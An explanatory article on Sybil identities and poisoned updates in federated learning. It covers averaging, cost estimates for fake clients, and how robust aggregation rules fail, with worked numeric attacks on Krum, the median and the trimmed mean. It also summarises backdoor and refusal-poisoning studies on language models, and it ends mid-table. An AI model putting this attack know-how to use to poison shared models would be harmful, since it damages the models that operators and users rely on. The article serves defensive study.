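# Detecting poisoned updates from anonymous or fake participants in federated learning

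## How federated training works and why fake identities matter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A central server combines those changes into a single shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and proposed the method for photographs and typed text on phones, which are valuable for training but often too private or too bulky to upload. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has since used it for next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard, and that Apple and Meta have built their own production systems. Researchers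 have also proposed it for hospitals, which may not be free to share their records.

A client is an identity that sends model updates to the server. It may represent a phone or a hospital, or be only a script, and one person may control several clients. The server has to accept updates from clients whose work it cannot inspect, so a client can send a harmful update, and someone who controls many clients can send many.

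### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. First, the server randomly picks clients from those that meet its conditions. A phone, for example, might check in only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not slow it or drain the battery. The chosen clients then download the current model and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data in small batches. For each batch, the program measures the error in the model's predictions and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it, often passing over the full data several times. The server then collects the results and averages them. Finally, it applies the average to the shared model, and the next round starts from the updated model.

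The client contributes an update, which is the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The update is a vector with one entry for each parameter. On phones it may have millions of entries, and Daly and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 10 to 20 million.

The usual formula for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the set of clients in that round, $w_{t+1}^k$ the model that client $k$ has after local training, and $n_k$ the number of training examples that client $k$ declares. The new shared model is

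$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

The fractions add up to one, so the server gets the same result if it adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\bigl(w_{t+1}^k - w_t\bigr).$$

Suppose three clients declare 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates would move one parameter by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.1. Their weights in the average are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter rises by 0.1 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.1.

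Weighting by data size makes statistical sense. If every client participates and takes a single step using all its data, the weighted average equals the step one computer would take on the pooled data. With several local steps, the two no longer match exactly, but McMahan and colleagues found that the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Daly and colleagues still list federated averaging and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice.

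*BRFID* (2026), a paper on federated systems for detecting network intrusions, points out that federated averaging assumes every participant acts in good faith and has no built-in way to detect or discount a hostile update.

### Phones and institutions

Researchers distinguish cross-device federations, which consist of very many personal devices, from cross-silo federations of a few organisations. The typical values below come from Avent and colleagues.

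| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other connected devices | Organisations such as hospitals and banks |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | 2 to 100 |
| How the server addresses them | No client identifiers | By a name or identity |
| Participation | Usually once per training task | Possibly every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | Relatively reliable |

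A cross-device task typically uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A single malicious phone has little influence on the average and may take part only once. In a federation of ten hospitals, a malicious member contributes a tenth of the average if all members are weighted equally, and it can adapt its attack from round to round.

Fake identities are easier to screen out in cross-silo training, where a consortium can ask a hospital for its licence, than in a service with hundreds of millions of users, which has no comparable document to request. But the cross-silo setting gives protection only if somebody checks. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) start from a hospital federation with open registration, where ten updates may come from ten hospitals or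 from one adversary with ten accounts.

### What a poisoned update is for

A poisoned update is one sent to damage the shared model or to plant chosen behaviour in it. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. For example, if the model predicts deaths in hospital, a client can swap the labels in its training data, marking patients who died as survivors and survivors as dead.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. The target may be as narrow as a single photograph that the attacker wants misclassified. A backdoor is a targeted attack that ties the wrong answer to a recurring feature, the trigger. Many papers, including one by Avent and colleagues, use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels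 every car with a racing stripe as a bird. The trigger can also be something an attacker wears. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in the training pictures. Because a backdoored model performs normally on ordinary inputs, measuring its overall accuracy may not reveal the attack.

An attacker can poison the training data and let the training program produce the update, or skip training and write the update directly. Writing it directly gives the attacker at least as much freedom, since they could write any update that poisoned data would produce. Much of the literature calls clients that may send arbitrary values "Byzantine", a term from the study of faults in distributed computing that covers both malfunctioning and malicious clients.

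### One adversary, many identities

A Sybil is one of several client identities that a single adversary secretly controls. It differs from a compromised client, which is a real participant's device or account that an adversary has taken over, and from an insider, a properly admitted participant that poisons its own updates. Sybils can cost an attacker less than compromised clients, each of which it has to break into. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) points out that creating Sybils may only require registering accounts, and *XFED* (2026) notes that emulators and virtual machines let an attacker multiply fake clients at relatively low cost.

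The classic argument that a server cannot tell whether two clients are really two parties predates federated learning and comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a machine, from an identity, the lasting label under which an entity sends messages. A system can observe only identities. Without a trusted agency, it can learn about the entities behind them only from its own tests or the word of other participants.

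One way to limit fake identities is to test participants' resources. Two identities can prove that they are distinct only by doing together something that one entity could not do alone. The system might give each of them a computational puzzle with a time limit, or a large block of random data to store. The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an adversary with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can present $\rho$ identities. For example, a puzzle that a low-end phone can solve in a minute would admit about a thousand identities from a machine a thousand times as fast. This limit holds only if the system tests everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers one after another, the adversary can reuse the same machine for each puzzle and create any number of identities. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the system can keep asking for pieces of the stored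 data, but an honest participant must then give up most of its storage for as long as it stays.

Vouching is no more reliable. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer for whom $q$ existing members vouch. An adversary that already holds $q$ accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If the honest members do not run their tests simultaneously, an adversary with no more resources than the weakest participant can also gain $\lfloor C/q \rfloor$ identities by splitting $C$ honest members into groups of $q$ and presenting a different identity to each group. With 100 honest members and $q = 5$, it gains 20 identities.

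Douceur concludes that a system without an identity authority can keep Sybils out only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone validates every identity at the same time, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty participants. These conditions are unrealistic in a large system. Douceur had peer-to-peer networks in mind, whereas a federation has a central server. That server can serve as the identity authority only if somebody establishes that each identity belongs to a different person or institution. A server that merely accepts registrations is in the same position as Douceur's lone party deciding whom to believe, so both results about tests apply to it.

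The argument shows that Sybils are possible, but does not establish whether creating them is worth the effort. Requiring participants to solve a hard puzzle for each identity may deter an attacker who has little to gain. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* interprets Douceur as proving that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity. In a federation, certification would mean that each participant holds a credential, which is a signed statement from an issuer that the holder may take part.

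### How many identities it takes

Under equal weights, $S$ Sybils among $H$ honest clients hold a share $S/(H+S)$ of the average. With ten honest clients:

| Sybils | All clients | Sybils' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17% |
| 5 | 15 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 15 | 25 | 60% |

Tertulino and colleagues used these four cases in experiments with ten simulated hospitals. Each Sybil declared the average honest data size, so ten fake registrations are enough to hold half the total weight.

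An adversary needs far more Sybils to get the same share of places in a large federation. Against a million honest phones, it needs about 10,000 Sybils to expect 1% of the places in each round, and a million to expect half. These figures assume that every client is equally likely to be available. That overstates how many Sybils the adversary needs, because honest phones are available only when idle and charging, while an emulator can be ready at any hour. If honest phones were available a tenth of the time, 10,000 always-available Sybils would compete with about 100,000 phones and could expect 9% of the places.

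Under federated averaging, an adversary may not need extra identities, because each client's weight depends on the data size it declares. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) stress in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has no effective way to check this figure. If ten honest clients have 1,000 examples each, one hostile client that claims 10,000 holds half the weight in the average, exactly as ten Sybils would. A claim of 15,000 raises its share to 60%. Such a claim can look plausible because honest clients' data sizes may also vary widely. In one of the partitions that Tertulino and colleagues used, the honest hospitals ranged from 8,653 to 105,576 admissions. The server can prevent this attack by giving all clients equal weight or by capping the declared size. Either defense makes the number of identities decisive again, and also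 undervalues clients that really do have more data.

### Three degrees of anonymity

A server's ability to count its clients and recognize returning ones depends on what information it has about them, and "anonymous" can describe quite different situations. If a client takes part under a known name, as a licensed hospital would, the server's operator can look up who sent an update, exclude that party, and perhaps hold it to a contract.

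A client may instead use a lasting pseudonym, such as Douceur's example of an identifier computed from a cryptographic public key. Nobody else can forge this identifier, and it stays the same between messages, so the server can link a client's messages and build up a history of its behaviour without learning its name. But anyone can generate another key instantly, so the server cannot tell from pseudonyms alone whether two clients are different people, and an adversary whose pseudonym has a bad record can return under a new one.

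The strongest form of anonymity makes messages unlinkable. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, call two messages unlinkable if an observer cannot sufficiently distinguish whether they are related, for example by having the same sender. McMahan and colleagues noted at the outset that averaging does not require information about where an update came from, so clients could send updates without identifying details through a network such as Tor, which hides the origin of internet traffic. This gives excellent privacy, but the server then has no history of each client's updates. Unless some other mechanism limits participation, the server cannot even determine whether five updates came from five clients or from one.

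### What the server cannot see

Names and histories would matter less if the server could judge each update by its content alone, but honest updates often differ greatly because the clients' data do. A phone's data reflect its owner's habits and a hospital's scans reflect the patients of its region, so honest updates can point in different directions, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains. Among the ten simulated hospitals in that same partition, the share of admissions that ended in death ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. A hospital at either end of that range may send an update very different from the others even if it trained correctly.

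Inspecting a client's training records would often be enough to tell whether its update was poisoned. The inspector might find that the labels had been swapped, or that there were no patients at all. But federated learning exists so that clients don't have to share those records, and as Bagdasaryan and colleagues emphasise, the server by design cannot see how a client produced its update. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Where the server does see each update, it has only the vector to judge by. If it rejects unusual updates, it may exclude the one hospital that treats a rare group of patients, and it will still accept an adversary that keeps its own updates close to the average.

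## How much damage fake clients can do

Researchers disagree about how much damage fake clients could do in practice. In small simulations, two fake clients (Sybils) were enough to ruin part of a model. In simulations closer in size to a phone service, attackers did much less harm because they controlled a far smaller share of the clients. The disagreement is mostly about what share is realistic, which depends on how hard it is to obtain extra identities.

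### Kinds of Sybil

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) classifies Sybils by the data they use, how closely they coordinate, and whether they stay in the federation.

| Dimension | Type | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Clones | Train on the same dataset |
| | Act-alikes | Train on different datasets |
| | Clowns | Make up updates without any data |
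| Coordination | Uncoordinated | Act separately |
| | Swarm | Synchronise now and then |
| | Puppets | Synchronise in every round |
| Churn | Remainers | Join and stay |
| | Churners | Leave and rejoin |

These choices affect what a server can detect. Clones tend to send similar updates, which the same researchers' defence, FoolsGold, looks for. Remainers can build a good reputation, while churners lose their history, good or bad, each time they rejoin. Most attacks published by 2020 used made-up updates and uncoordinated Sybils, and none used churn.

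Adding Sybils gives an adversary more influence but no more information. Every Sybil receives the same shared model, and none can see an honest client's update.

### Two Sybils against ten honest clients

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) reports an early experiment showing how few Sybils a targeted attack can need. Ten honest clients trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each client held the images of a single digit, so only one had any 1s. The researchers then added Sybils whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s, and trained for 3,000 rounds.

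| Sybils | 1s read as 7s | 1s read correctly | Accuracy on other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.8% |

Two Sybils made up only 17% of the clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client with images of 1s. The other nine honest clients had no images that contradicted the false label. Accuracy on the other digits barely changed. An operator who tested each digit separately would still have noticed that the model no longer recognised any 1s, whereas a backdoor could pass that test.

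This experiment is an extreme case because each client held examples of only one digit. If all ten clients had held 1s, the same reasoning suggests that the adversary would have needed closer to ten Sybils. But the experiment shows that a targeted attacker only has to outweigh the honest clients whose data contradict the attack, and there may be few of them for a rare kind of input.

### Prolonging the training

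Sybils can also prolong training and waste everyone's time and computing power, an attack that Fung and colleagues call training inflation. Some systems stop training once the updates become small or the error on test examples stops falling. Sybils can prevent both by repeatedly disturbing the model.

In their experiment, ten honest clients each held a random sample of all the digits, and five Sybils kept the training going indefinitely. A server would probably notice this, so the researchers also tried Sybils that stopped interfering after a while, either all at once or gradually, which let the adversary decide when training ended. They repeated the attack against a robust aggregation formula, which limits the effect of a bounded number of arbitrary updates. The formula failed when set to expect two attackers, but it prevented the attack when set to expect more attackers than there were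 Sybils. A server that trains for a fixed number of rounds would avoid the delay, though it might end up with a damaged model.

All these experiments are based on the assumption that the adversary can get its Sybils admitted. Fung and colleagues assume that the service either does not verify accounts and devices or has checks that the adversary can evade.

### The objection from scale

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that published attacks assumed implausible numbers of malicious clients. They noted that leading attacks let the adversary control up to 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy had typically simulated only 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round.

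The team estimated that an attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, so 250 million would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, but would then have to hide it from security software and keep its code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access to people's phones could probably make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

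They therefore proposed much lower limits for large federations of phones. An attacker who only tampers with the training data on devices might reach 0.1% of clients, and one who breaks into the devices and writes the updates directly might reach 0.01%. For Gboard, these shares would still mean a million and 100,000 phones. The limits are informed judgments based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not measurements of real attacks.

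The team then simulated attacks on overall accuracy using three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, which they divided among 34,000 clients. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, divided among 1,000 clients, and Purchase contains shopping records, divided among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients at random in each round and trained for 500 or 1,000 rounds. With plain averaging and no defence, they reported these accuracies:

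| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% write updates directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper gives two versions. The table uses those from the paper's introduction, which reports a loss of 2 percentage points from poisoned data and 10 from directly written updates. The detailed results show losses of about 5 points from poisoned data and about 2 from directly written updates. The results for directly written updates on the other two datasets are hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 clients is less than one client.

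Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to random selection, which leaves most rounds without an attacker. In the FEMNIST simulation, if 0.01% of clients are compromised, a round of 50 clients has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so an attacker can be expected in two or three of the 500 rounds. But real services may use up to 5,000 devices per round, and about four in ten rounds of that size would include an attacker at the same compromise rate. The team acknowledges that larger rounds make directly written updates more damaging under plain averaging, since a single one can stop the model from learning further.

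Their scoring of the attacks also favours the defender. It uses the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model ruined in the last round would still score well. This is reasonable if the operator tests every version and keeps the best one, but an operator who releases the final version could end up with a much less accurate model.

These problems weaken the case for plain averaging, but they matter less for the team's other main result. With robust aggregation, attacks by up to 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in most settings. Norm bounding, which limits the size of each update and takes little computation, worked about as well as more elaborate methods. But in a longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, its accuracy fell by just under 5 points, while two rules that need more computation showed no loss.

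The study's findings are limited to attacks on overall accuracy. The team acknowledges in an appendix that simple label swapping can plant a backdoor even in a system with state-of-the-art defences. The study also assumes that production systems already keep Sybils out. The team argues that if an adversary could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its device checks before using federated learning.

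### Invented clients may cost far less

An attacker can emulate phones instead of breaking into them. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that the attacker then fully controls its clients and does not have to hide from anyone else's security software. They found that these fake clients could substantially reduce a model's accuracy despite standard defences, even though the attacker knew nothing about the system beyond the shared models it received.

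Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the costs of compromised and fake clients in *Fake or Compromised?*. They assumed that an attacker could buy control of a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in a hundred had the target app and real user data. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients then has to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients need only 100 devices, which cost $100. They also considered a hybrid attack, in which the attacker uses data from a few compromised clients to generate realistic data for many fake ones.

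They tested these options on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine clients. The server used the median, which takes the middle value of each parameter across all updates. In each case below, the attacker controlled 20% of clients:

| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
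| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The hybrid attacks did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised clients at a small fraction of the cost. The wholly fake clients did less damage, but they also used a simpler attack method, so their lack of real data may not explain the whole difference. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) later found that fake clients could do severe damage under eight defences without any real data or knowledge of the defence in use.

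The hundredfold price difference depends entirely on the assumption that 1% of hijacked devices have the target app. That may be reasonable for traffic cameras, the example Mozaffari and colleagues use. But a much larger share of hijacked phones would have a popular keyboard, so using fake clients would save less money.

These studies also measure attackers as a share of the federation. Cao and Gong's standard experiment has 100 fake clients and 1,000 genuine ones, and Xie and colleagues' has 240 fake and 1,200 genuine. Running 240 emulators may be easy, but an attacker would need 200 million fake clients to reach the same ratio in a service with a billion phones, which is implausible even if each client is cheap.

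### What an extra identity costs

Whether an attack is realistic depends on the price of each identity and how many the attacker needs. The table below gives rough figures for an attacker that wants at least 10% of the places in each round. It uses the $25 phone and $1 hijacked device from the studies above, and assumes that all clients are equally likely to be available.

| Federation | Honest clients | Fakes needed | What each fake requires | Total cost |
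|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone service that checks devices | 1 billion | 111 million | A real phone, $25 | $2.8 billion |
| Small app without such checks | 10,000 | About 1,100 | A hijacked device, $1, or an emulator | $1,100 or less |
| Hospitals with open registration | 10 | 2 | An account | Almost nothing |
| Hospitals admitted by contract | 10 | 2 | A plausible institution | No market price |

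For the large phone service, Shejwalkar and colleagues' objection holds as long as the checks work. The checks would have to include device attestation, a hardware-backed statement that a phone is genuine, and prevent one phone from supporting many identities. Even if the checks failed and each fake cost only $1, the attacker would need $111 million. Keeping the fakes available around the clock might reduce that to about $11 million, which is still expensive for an attack that makes a keyboard's suggestions worse.

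Small apps are much more exposed to fake clients than large services are. Mozaffari and colleagues say that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake clients into services such as Gboard and Siri, but may be able to do so in applications built on third-party software. They base the first claim on *Back to the Drawing Board*, which assumes protection against Sybils. The second claim is more convincing, because someone with about a thousand dollars could take a tenth of the client places in an app with 10,000 users and no device checks.

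When the participants are institutions, very few are fake, and the damage depends on whether those few are admitted. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct poisoning impractical in this setting because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and maintain their software professionally. A member that attacked the others would risk legal action. Xie and colleagues agree that verified institutions are harder to attack or imitate.

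Targeted attacks can be cheaper than the table suggests, even in a large service. Suppose only one phone in 100,000 contains a rare phrase. A service with a billion phones would have 10,000 honest clients that train on it. If the two-to-one majority from the digit experiment were also enough here, an attacker would need 20,000 fakes, which would cost $500,000 at $25 each. This is a rough extrapolation, because a language model also learns about a phrase from related text. Still, an attacker who could not plausibly control 250 million phones might be able to attack a narrow target.

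### Language models and deployed systems

The results above date from 2024 or earlier and mostly concern small image classifiers. More recent work has begun to examine federated fine-tuning, in which clients jointly adapt an existing language model. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) looks at systems whose clients train and send only a small set of added parameters to save computing power and bandwidth. It finds these systems highly susceptible to malicious clients and reports that existing defences are often unstable on updates from large language models.

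*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports more mixed results for an attack in which malicious clients teach a language model to refuse requests about chosen topics or groups of people. Refusals became more common as the malicious share of clients rose from 1% to 20%, but at 10% the model still refused less than 10% of the time. At 20%, the malicious clients had displaced honest ones that supplied ordinary instructions and safety training, so the model also became less helpful and less safe in general, a decline an operator might notice.

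Neither study establishes what share of clients an attacker could realistically control. A 10% share is a hundred times the highest that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical on phones, but a single hostile member would make up 10% of a federation of ten institutions. Studies of other models also still use small federations. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, tests fine-tuning an image classifier with ten clients, of which one, three, five or all ten are malicious. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, complain that studies differ so much in their data, attacks and measures that it is hard to judge how they apply to real systems.

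All the attacks described here were simulated. These studies document no attacks on deployed systems, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because the provider has no unpoisoned model for comparison.

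## Aggregation rules that limit outliers

A server that cannot tell which updates an adversary sent can still limit the effect of a few extreme ones by replacing averaging with a robust aggregation rule. The rule's output is guaranteed to stay close to the honest updates only while the share of malicious clients is below a threshold called the breakdown point. An adversary that can register fake clients (Sybils) can raise its share to that threshold, so these rules help only if something else limits the number of identities.

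Plain averaging tolerates no attackers at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one attacker who knows the other updates can make any weighted average equal any vector $U$. If the server gives client $i$'s update $g_i$ the weight $\lambda_i$, the attacker sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i\, g_i\Bigr).$$

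Five honest clients might send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, which average 1.0. An attacker who joins them and wants an average of −5 can send −35, since (5 − 35)/6 = −5. If the attacker instead adds two Sybils that each send −5, the average of the seven updates is −0.71, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across all clients. If $g_i[j]$ is client $i$'s change to parameter $j$, the rule is

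$$\mathrm{Med}(g_1,\dots,g_n)[j] = \mathrm{median}\bigl(g_1[j],\dots,g_n[j]\bigr).$$

The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest share $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

$$\mathrm{TM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)[j] = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_j} x .$$

In the example with two Sybils, the sorted updates are −5, −5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is 0.9. A trimmed mean that removes two values at each end keeps 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so it also gives 0.9.

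As long as fewer than half of the clients are Sybils, the median stays within the range of the honest values. Four Sybils lower it to 0.8, the lowest honest value. The trimmed mean gives the same protection only if the server removes at least as many values at each end as there are Sybils. If it still removes two when four have joined, two of the −5s remain and the result is −1.46. The server therefore has to guess the number of Sybils to choose $\beta$, but not to use the median.

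An aggregate within the range of the honest updates may still move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and malicious updates of −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. The attackers are a minority and the median is an honest client's value, but the attack succeeds because the honest updates differ in sign.

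More clients do not remove the attackers' influence either. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules when all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. For $n$ clients with $s$ examples each and a malicious share $\alpha$, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The median's error has an extra term of $1/s$, but its guarantee needs weaker assumptions. With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and 10% malicious clients, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.003, leaving out constants. Adding honest clients and Sybils in the same proportion shrinks only the 0.003.

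Both rules are fast, but they treat each parameter separately, and *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that their accuracy depends suboptimally on the number of parameters. Small errors add up across parameters. If Sybils shift each of 10 million parameters by 0.0001, the whole update moves by $0.0001 \times \sqrt{10^7}$, or about 0.32.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

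Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and selects one of them. A simpler version would select the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two Sybils working together can defeat it. In the example, one Sybil could send −65 and the other −10. The average of all seven updates is then −10, and the server selects the second Sybil's update because the average minimises the total squared distance.

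Krum avoids this problem by ignoring distant updates. The operator supplies $f$, the number of malicious clients to expect. For each client $i$, the server finds the set $N_i$ of its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and computes the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2 .$$

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score. With two Sybils and $f=2$, it counts three neighbours for each client. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all score 0.06, while 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14. Each Sybil has one identical neighbour, but its other two are honest, which raises its score to 68.45. Krum breaks ties in favour of the client with the lowest number, so it selects 0.9 if the clients are numbered in the order listed.

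Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f+2$, which ensures that a Sybil's counted neighbours cannot all be other Sybils. Suppose four Sybils join the five honest clients and the operator correctly sets $f=4$. The condition fails because nine clients are fewer than the required 11. Krum now counts three neighbours, and each Sybil has three identical ones, so Krum selects a Sybil update with a score of zero. Setting $f=3$, the largest value that nine clients allow, would have produced 1.0. The operator can therefore set $f$ too high as well as too low.

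With six Sybils, no permitted value of $f$ prevents Krum from selecting their update, −5. The largest $f$ allowed for 11 clients is 4, at which Krum scores each update by its distance to its five nearest neighbours. Each Sybil has five identical neighbours, so its score is zero.

Even with few Sybils, the proof holds only if honest updates vary little compared with the size of the true gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the error at the current model. For seven clients and two attackers, Blanchard and colleagues' condition requires the gradient to be more than 7.3 times the honest updates' standard deviation. The five honest updates in the example average 1.0 and have a standard deviation of 0.14, so they fall just short. Real updates will often fall further short, because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best fit.

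Choosing one update discards the work of every other client, so Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example with two Sybils, setting $m=5$ recovers the honest average of 1.0. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) slightly changes the scoring so that the rule tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$.

### Norm bounding

Norm bounding limits how large each update can be and then averages them. With a cap of $M$, the server replaces each update by

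$$\frac{g_i}{\max\bigl(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/M\bigr)},$$

which shrinks oversized updates to length $M$ without changing their direction. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that this considerably limited known backdoor attacks, many of which relied on enlarging the malicious update. It also warns that an attacker could design the most harmful update that fits under the cap.

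A cap of 1.2 leaves all five honest updates in the example unchanged and reduces each −5 to −1.2. The average is then 0.37 with two Sybils and −0.2 with six. Because the cap applies to each identity, an attacker can still gain influence by adding identities. With a cap of $M$, $S$ Sybils among $n$ clients can move the average by up to $SM/n$. This helps explain why norm bounding performed well in the phone simulations of Shejwalkar and colleagues, where at most 1% of clients were malicious. Cao and Gong found that fake clients could still reduce accuracy when the server combined a cap with the trimmed mean.

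The operator also has to choose the cap $M$. A low cap reduces the influence of honest clients with large updates, while a high one lets Sybils change the model more. To enforce any cap, the server must either see each update or obtain a cryptographic proof of its size.

The table compares the rules on the same example, each configured for two Sybils. Multi-Krum averages all but two updates.

| Rule | 2 Sybils | 4 Sybils | 6 Sybils |
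|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.71 | −1.67 | −2.27 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.8 | −5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | −1.46 | −2.47 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.8 | −5 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | −0.71 | −3.03 |
| Norm bounding | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.2 |

Of the five robust rules, norm bounding gives the worst result with two Sybils and the least harmful result with six. The median and Krum work well until the Sybils are a majority, but then the Sybils have complete control.

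The rules also differ in what they require of the operator and the server. The last column shows how the server's work grows, where $d$ is the number of parameters.

| Rule | Operator chooses | Condition | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing | $n > 2f$ | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | Share to cut, $\beta$ | $\beta n \ge f$, $\beta < 1/2$ | $dn\log n$ |
| Krum | $f$ | $n > 2f+2$ | $dn^2$ |
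| Multi-Krum | $f$ and $m$ | $n > 2f+2$ | $dn^2$ |
| Norm bounding | Cap, $M$ | None, but harm grows with $f$ | $dn$ |

Krum's computing time matters little with ten hospitals, but in a round of 5,000 phones the server would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates.

### Why no rule works once half the clients are Sybils

Suppose five Sybils join the five honest clients and send −0.8, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2. The server receives two groups of the same size and spread, and it would receive the same ten numbers if the negative group were honest and the positive group were the Sybils. A rule that treats all identities alike must give the same output in both situations. An output of 1 is right in one situation and wrong by 2 in the other, while an output of 0 is wrong by 1 in both. If the rule picks a group at random, it picks the Sybils half the time.

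Once Sybils outnumber honest clients, a rule that favours the majority will favour the Sybils. A better formula cannot solve this problem, because the updates contain no information about which group is honest. The server needs other evidence, such as data it trusts or knowledge of who the clients are.

### When honest clients disagree

Robust rules can reach the limit of one half only if honest clients send similar updates. When clients hold different kinds of data, their updates may differ too, and the rules can then fail even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which an odd number of honest clients send updates that alternate between −1 and +1. The average is close to 0, but the median and Krum both output whichever value is more common and ignore nearly half of the clients.

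They found the same problem when training a classifier on handwritten digits. The first test had 20 honest clients, and some digits were much rarer than others. The second had 25 clients, five of them malicious, and used a mimic attack, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client's update. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are legitimate updates, but they give that client's data too much weight. The table also includes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

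| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, different data | Mimic attack, different data | Mimic attack with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
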